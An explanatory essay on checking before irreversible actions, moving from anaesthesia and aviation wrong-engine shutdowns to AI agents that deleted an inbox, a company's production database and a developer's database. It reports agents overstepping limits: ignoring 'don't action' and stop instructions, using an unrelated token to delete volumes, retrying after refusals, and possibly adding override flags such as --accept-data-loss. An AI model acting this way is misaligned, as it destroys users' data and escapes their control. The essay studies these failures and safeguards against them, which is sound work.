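Anaesthetists face a similar problem when they put a breathing tube into an unconscious patient's windpipe, because the tube can slip into the gullet instead. The patient then gets no oxygen and may die within minutes. Reassuring signs, such as a rising chest and mist in the tube, can appear whether the tube is in the windpipe or the gullet. Blood oxygen can also stay normal for several minutes if the patient breathed pure oxygen beforehand.

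Exhaled carbon dioxide is a far better sign, because the lungs release it with every breath and the stomach does not. The anaesthetist connects a monitor to the tube and looks for a steady rise and fall over several breaths, since a stomach may hold a little carbon dioxide that soon runs out. The check can raise a false alarm if the patient's heart has stopped, because little carbon dioxide then reaches the lungs. But the anaesthetist can take the tube out and try again, which is usually much safer than leaving a misplaced tube in.

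Nuclear operators learned about uninformative signs at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. But the light went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it actually closed, so the sign had a likelihood ratio of 1.

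Many plants now use emergency procedures printed in two columns. The left column gives each action with the response the operators should see, and the right column tells them what to do if they don't see it. This is a simplified example:

| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| Check that the reactor has shut down: control rods fully inserted, neutron level falling | Shut the reactor down by hand. If that fails, go to the procedure for a reactor that will not shut down |
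| Check that the turbine has stopped taking steam: all stop valves closed | Close the valves by hand |

This is a predicted-versus-observed check prepared in advance, so operators don't have to invent a prediction in an emergency. They also can't easily explain away a missing response, because the page already lists what to do about it. At Kegworth, a similar page might have read "left engine vibration normal", with an instruction in the second column to reopen the right throttle if it was not.

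The format depends on its writers choosing the right expected responses. If they had chosen "shaking stops", the Kegworth pilots would have ticked it and carried on. The format also covers only the emergencies its writers foresaw, and the Boeing manual had no procedure for vibration and smoke together.

### Two pilots and one lever

Airlines also guard against shutting down the wrong engine by requiring both pilots to agree. The details vary, but a typical drill runs as follows:

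1. The pilots look at the instruments and say which engine has failed.
2. One pilot touches that engine's throttle and names it. The other looks at the throttle and says "confirmed".
3. The first pilot closes it, and both check how the engines and the aircraft respond.
4. They confirm the fuel lever in the same way before either of them moves it.

The drill is good at catching a slip of the hand, such as reaching for the left lever after correctly deciding on the right one. It catches a wrong diagnosis only if the second pilot reads the instruments independently. The Kegworth commander's order did not name an engine, and he was relying only on the first officer to tell him which one had failed. Saying "confirmed" would have added as little as the checks by the second and third pharmacists, who misread the dose of immune globulin.

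The crew of TransAsia Airways flight 235 had even less time. Their ATR 72 propeller aircraft took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015 and crashed into a river less than three minutes later, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. During the climb, the right propeller feathered, meaning its blades turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. According to FlightGlobal, the Taiwanese Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016) found that the crew did not carry out the procedures for identifying the failure, and that the pilot flying then reduced power on the working left engine.

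Taiwan Today reports that a stall warning, which means an aircraft is close to losing lift, sounded seven seconds after he pulled the left lever partway back. This was useful evidence against his diagnosis, since throttling back a failed engine should make hardly any difference, whereas throttling back the only working one will slow a climbing aircraft. It was not conclusive, because an aircraft on one engine can also slow down if the pilot holds its nose too high. The pilot still shut down the left engine, 46 seconds after the right propeller had feathered, according to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015).

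A second experienced captain was sitting beside him and was qualified to confirm the choice. *transasia airways atr72 600 b22816 flight ge235* quotes the investigators' findings that neither pilot got the relevant engine information from the other, and that the pilot flying did not respond properly to what his colleague told him. Eight seconds before the crash he said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle." The South China Morning Post's *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine* adds that he had failed a simulator check the year before because he did not know enough about engine failures.

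The US National Transportation Safety Board later found the same kind of mistake on a Boeing 737-200 cargo flight from Honolulu on 2 July 2021. The right engine had been losing thrust. After reducing power on both engines, the pilots decided the left one had failed and relied on the damaged right engine until they had to ditch in the sea. Both pilots survived. They had left the left engine, which still worked, running near idle, so they could have tested their diagnosis at any time by pushing its throttle forward.

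### While the throttle is closed and the fuel is still on

Closing a throttle is easy to reverse. At Kegworth the pilots closed the right throttle about 1 minute 45 seconds before they cut the fuel, and until then they could have restored the engine's power by moving one lever. Trimble considers that throttling back an engine would have been entirely appropriate if the instruments gave no clear answer, because the commander could then have tried the other engine.

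Reopening the right throttle would have been another good test. The shaking would probably have come back if that engine was damaged, while a healthy engine would have added thrust and left the flight as smooth as before. More power could further harm a damaged engine, so a pilot would open the throttle gradually and watch the gauges.

Cutting the fuel made the mistake harder to undo, though not impossible at first. Trimble thinks there was still time to restart the right engine when the commander added power at 3,000 feet, less than five minutes before the crash. At 900 feet, 54 seconds remained. The failing left engine probably could not supply enough air pressure to turn the right one, and the printed procedure for restarting after a double failure covered only the left engine. The commit point therefore fell somewhere in the descent, when the crew no longer had enough time for a restart.

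Delay is dangerous when an engine really is on fire, so pilots have to make their checks quickly. The Kegworth crew believed they had a fire, but they had no fire warning, and their checklist did not call for a shutdown on vibration or smoke alone. Leaving the right engine idling for another minute would have added very little risk.

Some actions have no reversible first step like closing a throttle. A surgeon cannot partly cut a duct to see whether it was the right one, and checking the result of an AI agent's action is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. In such cases, the evidence has to come before the action, or from a trial on something expendable, such as a copy of the file.

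## AI agents that deleted data, and asking the user first

AI agents deleted an executive's emails in February 2026, a company's booking records in April and the contents of a developer's website in July. Nobody had attacked the agents, and none of the users had asked for a deletion. Each agent could have asked its user first, and many agents now show an approval prompt before they act. Such a prompt is a kind of read-back and can fail in some of the same ways.

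### The inbox and the missing rule

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began running commands to trash every message older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

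A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue thinks her large inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out her instruction. The agent had worked well on a test inbox, but that inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction and reveal the problem.

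Her explanation is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she also asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That answer is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question contained the rule and the model could have answered the same way even if the summary had dropped it.

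The agent misread a request for suggestions as permission to delete. The deletions may have stayed reversible for longer than Yue feared, because Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

She lacked a precondition gate. She had meant her rule to work as one, but it existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and her email account accepted the agent's commands without requiring her approval. If she had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the rule would have done no harm. A read-back at the start would not have helped, since the agent could have repeated the rule correctly and lost it an hour later. If the agent had restated what it was about to do just before the first deletion, she would have had a chance to refuse.

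### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere. Railway hosted PocketOS's database, though *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) at one point attributes Cursor to Railway.

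Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway, and within nine seconds the production database and the backups stored on the same volume were gone.

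When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model composes this kind of explanation after the fact, so it is not a record of what led to the deletion. It does fit the events, though, since the agent was wrong about the volume, which held the company's live data.

The commit point depended on how someone deleted a volume. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

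Accounts differ on what PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. In his first post, on Saturday, Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. On Sunday he wrote that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Before the recovery, people had arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings, which Crane spent the day reconstructing from payments and emails.

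Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

The missing check was a precondition gate that would have looked up which environment used the volume and blocked the deletion if it was production. A read-back might have failed, because Crane could reasonably have said yes if the agent had asked, "Delete the staging volume to fix the login problem?"

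### A comparison that erased a database

The July incident became known through a developer's post on Reddit. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal project and let it run commands to repair the database's structure.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can rebuild the structure in a scratch copy called a shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, "with no prompt". The agent had entered the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

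The command reset all 22 tables, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab.ru (2026). It deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables no longer existed, because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files that didn't include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

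The agent may have mistaken the production database for a disposable one, as SecurityLab.ru puts it, or overlooked that Prisma would empty any database it was given. A gate that refused to use a shadow database already containing users' data could have caught either mistake. Prisma wipes the database first, so the commit point was when the command started. Comparing the result with a prediction afterward could only have revealed the loss.

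The same mistake can happen without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes running the same command with the production address in the same place and losing every table.

| Incident | Wrong interpretation | Commit point | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | The agent may delete messages without approval | When the agent trashes the messages, or up to 30 days later if she can restore them | A gate outside the conversation, or a restatement before the first deletion |
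| PocketOS | The volume belongs only to the test system | When Railway receives the request | A gate that looks up what uses the volume |
| July database | The database is disposable, or the command won't empty it | When the command starts | A gate that refuses a shadow database with live data in it |

### Rules kept only in the instructions

Two of the three agents had instructions that should have stopped them. Yue's agent probably lost its rule during compaction. The PocketOS agent could still quote its rules after the deletion, so it had kept them but not followed them. Repeating the user's rules after every compaction could prevent the first failure but not the second.

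One of the PocketOS rules was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent did, although its purpose was clear. A longer list of forbidden commands would also have gaps. For example, it probably wouldn't include `prisma migrate diff`, because that command sounds harmless.

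Crane argues that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the companies whose systems carry out the deletions should build in the protection. The argument is strong when actions are irreversible, because an instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence what the model does next, and it cannot block a command. Written instructions are therefore a poor last layer of protection, but they are still useful as a first layer because they can cover situations that no programmer foresaw.

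Warnings have a similar weakness if the agent reads them instead of the user. Madden points out that some database tools block a dangerous command and then show the option that overrides the block, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish its task may add the option. The user never sees the warning, so there is no hear-back. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not be enough if the agent could type it too, and a text message to the user's phone would be safer.

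### How often agents exceed their authority

People report dramatic failures and rarely mention the thousands of tasks that went well, so the incidents can't show how often agents overstep. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this in a test environment. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised. They described each case in three parts:

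- the user's instruction
- what counts as completing the task
- the specific actions that lie outside the user's authorisation

In one test, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to read a forum but not to post there under the user's name. The agent exceeded its authority by posting a reply that contained sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools:

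286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, because an agent can be able to delete a file without having permission to. They also made sure the agent could complete every task without exceeding its authority. Another language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Defences against attackers would therefore not prevent many of these cases, and they would not have prevented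 any of the three incidents.

The 19.2% is probably too high for everyday use, since the researchers built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But the judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, which could make the figure too low. The figure also covers more than lost data. In 36.6% of the runs where agents overstepped, the forbidden action, such as reacting to the user's own code proposal without permission, did no direct harm to safety or privacy. That leaves about 12% of all runs with a potentially harmful overstep, and these include harms other than deleted data.

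### What a useful prompt shows

If a prompt shows only "Proceed?", the user has to guess what the agent is about to do. Showing the command helps, but the user may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that gave too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows the agent to run whatever the script contains.

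A better prompt gives the exact target, the number of items, the effect and whether the user can undo it. The table's wording and the number of emails are invented.

| Incident | Prompt with little information | Prompt with the four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | "Clean up inbox. Proceed?" | "Move 1,400 messages from your main inbox to the trash? You can restore them for 30 days." |
| PocketOS | "Send volumeDelete for 3d2c42fb. Proceed?" | "Delete 1 volume, which your production system is using, and all backups on it? You cannot undo this." |
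| July database | "Run prisma migrate diff. Proceed?" | "Empty all 22 tables in your production database? You cannot undo this." |

A different fact would have exposed the error in each case. Yue expected the agent to delete nothing, so seeing any number of messages listed for deletion would have alarmed her. Crane would have noticed the word "production", and the developer would have noticed that a comparison was about to empty the tables. Users who know whether they can undo the action can judge how carefully to read the rest.

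The approval should also cover only what the prompt lists. Madden compares the older `--accept-data-loss` option to a blank cheque, because it accepted any loss that resulted. In the newer Prisma 8, a user who approves an update accepts only the deletions listed in the current plan. If the plan changes, the user must approve it again.

### Who writes the text the user confirms

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) begins with a traveller who has a long conversation with a booking agent about flying business class or economy. The traveller wants economy and ends by saying, "go ahead and book it". The agent misinterprets the conversation and books a business-class seat the traveller can't afford.

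CHEQ is an internet draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards. It proposes that the airline's computer hold the booking until the traveller has confirmed it:

1. The agent sends the booking request to the airline's server.
2. The server recognises that the request comes from an agent. It holds the booking and sends back a link, which the agent passes to the traveller's browser.
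3. The traveller opens the link and logs in to a confirmation server, which the airline or a trusted third party runs.
4. The confirmation server gets the details of the booking from the airline and shows them. The airline has signed them digitally, so nobody can alter them unnoticed.
5. If the traveller accepts, the airline makes the booking, and the agent collects the result.

The airline, not the language model, therefore supplies the text that the traveller confirms. This matters most when the agent is wrong about what its request will do. Suppose the agent tells the traveller "economy" but sends the airline a request for business class. If the agent wrote the prompt, it would show "economy" and the traveller would accept. The airline's text would show business class, because that is the booking it received. Similarly, the PocketOS agent would probably have written "staging volume", while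 Railway could have checked and found that the volume was in production.

A prompt written by the agent can still reveal some errors. If the agent has misunderstood the traveller and writes "I'm booking business class for $1,200", the traveller can correct it, because this restatement shows the misunderstanding. "I'm booking the flight we discussed" would not reveal the error, because it fits both what the traveller meant and what the agent understood.

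The airline's text also has gaps. The draft's sample confirmation shows the flight number, date and price of $1,200, but not the cabin, which is what the agent got wrong. A traveller who wanted economy would have to notice the error from the price. The airline doesn't know what the traveller and the agent discussed, so it has to show every detail that could matter, and the traveller has to check those details against what they wanted.

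The server also has to detect that a request comes from an agent. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that it could use the access token, the internet address or the account to do this. At PocketOS, the agent used a token intended for ordinary software, and Railway's system treated the request like any other. Railway could have required confirmation for every deletion, but customers also use scripts that run with no one present to confirm. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, which protects the data without stopping those scripts.

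CHEQ expired in April 2026 with its detailed technical specification still blank, so it is an idea for designing prompts, not a working standard. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that the agent write the approval message, including the summary, details and buttons, while a fixed list determines which irreversible actions need approval. This makes it easy to reach the right person through Slack or email, but if the agent misinterprets something, the message that person approves can contain the same error.

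### Do people read the prompts?

Users may approve most requests because most deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that they are careless. Researchers have to plant bad requests to find out whether users catch them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a set of 18 actions by an AI assistant, 11 of them necessary and seven overreaching. Someone who approved all 18 without reading them would be right 61% of the time. Researchers therefore need separate counts of the bad requests people approve and the good ones they refuse.

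*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests different ways of presenting information in prompts. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions. Two of the interfaces contained identical facts, but one listed earlier actions by time and the other organised them around their combined consequences. Any difference between these two groups can't be due to the amount of information, but with only 20 people in each group, it could be due to differences between the people.

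Experiments like these probably overestimate how many errors people catch at work. Twelve or 18 decisions are too few to show habituation, in which people respond less and less to a warning they see repeatedly. Participants also soon learn to look for planted errors when seven requests in 18 are bad, whereas a developer might approve hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one appears. Haneda's controllers had learned from experience to distrust a display that often gave unnecessary warnings.

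Reports from real use suggest that many people stop reading approval prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", so had no chance to object. Some did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how risky automatic approval is.

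*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than greater trust in the agent. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as permission to stop asking about those actions.

Asking less often would leave people more attention for each prompt. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, five of which the user can't undo, and one of those irreversible actions is wrong every 20 working days (invented figures). Over those 20 days, a tool that asks about everything will show 4,000 prompts, which would take 11 hours to read at ten seconds each. A tool that asks only about irreversible actions will show 100, which would take 17 minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings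 for those that are hard to reverse. Both approaches work only if someone has sorted the actions correctly. A tool that classed `prisma migrate diff` as harmless would have let it run without asking.

When users can undo an agent's actions, how often it should ask for confirmation depends on how often it is wrong and how long its mistakes take to repair. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people handled an agent's errors by reviewing its work from the beginning, correcting the mistake and redoing the steps that followed. They wanted some checkpoints along the way, but one participant would rather have done the whole task alone than check each step. When the agent was accurate, people were content with fewer confirmations. This reasoning doesn't apply to deleting a database, which users can't simply undo.

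People also need something to check the prompt against. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people review finished agent runs that contained errors. Participants found more errors when they could see a diagram of how the agent had done the work, and they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. Reviewing a finished run is too late to prevent a deletion, but a prompt could let users cross-check beforehand by linking to Railway's own page about the volume, so that they need not rely on the agent's description.

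### When an agent must ask, and whether it does

Developers differ on when an agent should ask the user first. According to Crane, Cursor recommends human approval for privileged operations and offers a Plan Mode that should only read until the user approves. He adds that in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite instructions to stop, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing that mode. The coding agents Codex and Copilot CLI let users approve a single action or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. Anthropic introduced Auto Mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, partly to reduce approval fatigue.

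Other companies build the requirement into the tool that the agent uses. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it blocks its most destructive commands until a human explicitly consents. Prisma (2026) extended this to `db push --accept-data-loss`, which can also lose data, less than two weeks before the July incident. Railway's built-in agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect, but the PocketOS agent did not go through Railway's agent.

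Some designs rely on the agent to judge when it is unsure. Besides listing irreversible actions, Liang and colleagues' protocol makes an agent ask the user when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold. The threshold helps when the agent is unsure which of two files to act on, but not when it is confident and wrong, as Keysar and Henly's speakers often were.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of those in which they didn't. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the researchers still found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked.

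Asking may not have caused all of this difference. Some tasks probably make the limits of the agent's authority more obvious, which would lead agents both to ask and to stay within those limits. Even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent asked every time, agents would still exceed their authority in about one run in seven.

The simulated user in these tests refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, and never got tired or clicked "yes" out of habit. So an agent that asked a question and still overstepped had either taken the forbidden action without proposing it or gone ahead after a refusal. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had a similar experience. After several refusals, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A user's refusal reliably prevents an action only if the software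 also blocks it.

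## Automatic checks on an AI agent's actions

Software can check every action an agent proposes, including the thousands that no user would want to approve by hand. It can block an action unless its preconditions are met, then compare the result with a prediction afterwards. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks as it does human reviewers, but they test only what someone thought to build into them.

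### Deleting old records, step by step

Suppose the owner of an online shop with 20,000 customers tells an agent, "Delete customer records older than two years." The agent writes a database command that deletes the record of every customer who opened an account before 5 December 2024.

| Step | What the software reads | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition gate | The command, the database's structure and address, the list of backups, and a count of the matching records | The command is malformed, a named column doesn't exist, this is the wrong database, or there is no backup from today |
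| Execution | The command it is about to run | The command differs from the one the gate approved |
| Result check | The number of records deleted, in every table | The number differs from the gate's count |

The database can run the deletion as a transaction, which keeps it provisional until a final instruction makes it permanent. This moves the commit point from the start of the deletion to the end, so the software can check the result before committing. If deleting the customers also deletes 40,000 of their orders, which the gate didn't count, the software can cancel the whole transaction.

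But suppose the owner meant customers who have bought nothing for two years. There are 3,000 of them, and the agent's command also matches 9,000 customers who still buy. The gate counts 12,000 matches and the database deletes 12,000 records. The result check passes because both numbers come from the same misreading and therefore agree.

Someone has to write the rules for an automatic check beforehand. A rule against deleting any customer who has ordered in the past two years would catch the error. So would a limit of 5,000 deletions at a time, which works like the printed maximum dose on a hospital ward.

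### Commands that cannot work

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well a simple gate catches invalid shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system). The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. People had written 1,986 of them as valid examples. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors into valid commands, in equal numbers: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--colour`) or an invalid short option (such as `-c`).

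The gate checks the command without running it. It uses the shell to check the syntax, looks up the program's name, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text. If it can't extract a list, it lets the options through. The whole check typically takes under three milliseconds.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
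| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms in the second row came from real options that were missing from the extracted lists. The check in the third row skips options with one dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, which could be one option or two. It still caught as many errors, but only because none of the damaged commands had an error in that kind of option.

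The catch rates also partly reflect the design of the test. The first two checks catch exactly half of the errors because half of the damaged commands had broken syntax or named a nonexistent program. They catch all of that half because Althoubi used the same two system tools to confirm that those commands were invalid. The false alarm rates are more informative because they come from commands that people wrote. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so they don't show how many real errors the gate would catch.

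### Edits that land in the wrong place

An invalid command usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again, but an edit to a file can go wrong silently. Suppose an agent reads a program and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone inserts a line near the top before the edit takes effect. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent receives a success message.

Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first specified the correct result, then changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines, and then applied the edit.

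| How the edit finds its target | Correct after the file changed | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, close match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The line-number figure is for a shift of one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

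A line number can point to the wrong text after a file changes, just as "the patient in bed 4" can mean a different person after a ward moves its patients. Quoted text works more like the name on a wristband, which makes the nurse stop if it doesn't match. The exact-match edits failed with an error when the quoted text wasn't in the file. The agent then has to read the file again, which takes little time.

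Accepting a close match avoids most of these failures but becomes risky when an edit has several parts, each with less text to match. In that case, 39% of edits went wrong silently. Althoubi's own method accepts a close match only if it is clearly better than the next best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary close matching.

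The shop's agent could use the same principle by listing the customers it intends to delete by name and number, so the software can refuse if a number no longer belongs to that name. This would keep the agent from deleting rows it didn't intend to delete, but not from deleting the intended rows for a wrong reason. Althoubi says the checker has no access to the model's intent, so a valid command with a harmful effect passes. The shop's command is valid, and so was the `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied a developer's database in July.

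### A hundred false alarms for each error

Let b be the share of commands that are invalid, r the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of valid commands that it stops. Then

false alarms per error caught = f(1 − b) ÷ rb.

If one command in 1,000 is invalid (a hypothetical rate), 100,000 commands will contain 100 invalid ones. The gate with all three checks will catch about 96 of them. It will also stop 10% of the 99,900 valid commands, or 9,990, which is 104 false alarms per error caught. Skipping ambiguous options reduces this ratio to 73. If one command in ten were invalid, there would be about one false alarm per error caught.

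Whether 104 false alarms per real error is too many depends on who handles them. If each alarm took a person ten seconds, checking 100,000 commands would take 28 hours and find 96 errors, most of which would have produced an error message anyway. The person would soon approve everything. An agent can handle a false alarm by rewriting the command or looking up the option, and it won't become careless after a thousand of them.

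Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when its syntax or program name is wrong, and warning the agent about suspicious options. This makes wrong blocks very unlikely, but they can still happen because the name lookup misses shortcuts that users have defined. However, the agent can ignore a warning.

### Gates on identifiers, observations and consent

Other gates come closer to the meaning of an action by checking what the agent has learned before it acts. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe one for a car's voice assistant. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposes each action, and 25 checks written as ordinary code examine it. Three of these checks work as follows:

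- **Identifiers.** The assistant may use an identifier only if an earlier search or reading returned it. It can't send the driver to a destination code it has made up.
- **Observations.** If a rule depends on a fact, the assistant must look up that fact first. One rule says that windows open more than 20% must close when the air conditioning goes on, so the assistant has to read the window positions before switching it on.
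- **Consent.** For certain actions, the record must contain a question to the driver and a "yes". Opening a window beyond 25% with the air conditioning on is one of them.

The software also calculates what the car's state would be after the proposed action. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the software returns the air-conditioning request with the two missing commands to close them.

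Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with simulated drivers and 30 hidden tasks, each attempted three times.

| | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where all three tries succeeded | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks where at least one try succeeded | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Average success of a single try | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Text processed per try | 362,000 tokens | 82,000 tokens |
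| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

A token is a word or part of a word. The first row matters most for actions nobody can undo, and its difference of 16 tasks against 15 could easily be chance. A driver would also have to wait 16 seconds longer for each reply.

The system's best result was a 90% success rate in single tries on tasks where the assistant had to admit that it lacked a tool or a piece of information. Its worst was 50%, on ambiguous requests. Code can check whether the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. An identifier that the agent has seen can also be the wrong one.

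Agents also take unauthorised actions most often when requests are ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of trap. Training may not easily fix this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant.

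A gate also has to identify which tools can destroy something. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that these labels are only advisory. A gate that relied on them would let through a destructive tool mislabelled as read-only.

The car system also uses a language model to translate the manufacturer's written policy into code, and a mistranslated rule would apply to every action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Current models may do better, but a person should still read the translated rules before relying on them.

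### A checker that doesn't hear the agent's account

An agent that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) therefore count a check as verification only if a separate component gives the verdict and the agent has to obey it. They prefer the checker to be a different model or ordinary code.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate process to check an agent's work on computer tasks. When the agent thinks it has finished, the checker receives only the user's exact request and permission to inspect the machine. It doesn't see the agent's plan, messages or reasons for thinking the task is done. In one case, the agent had to add 14 events to a calendar. A copy in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the checker looked in the calendar itself, found eight, and sent the agent back to work.

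The table shows the checker's final verdicts on 105 tasks. In three others, the agent never declared that it had finished.

| | Correct result | Flawed result |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Checker rejected it | 1 | 8 |

The checker passed 97% of correct results and 89% of flawed ones, so a pass is hardly evidence of success (the likelihood ratio is about 1.1).

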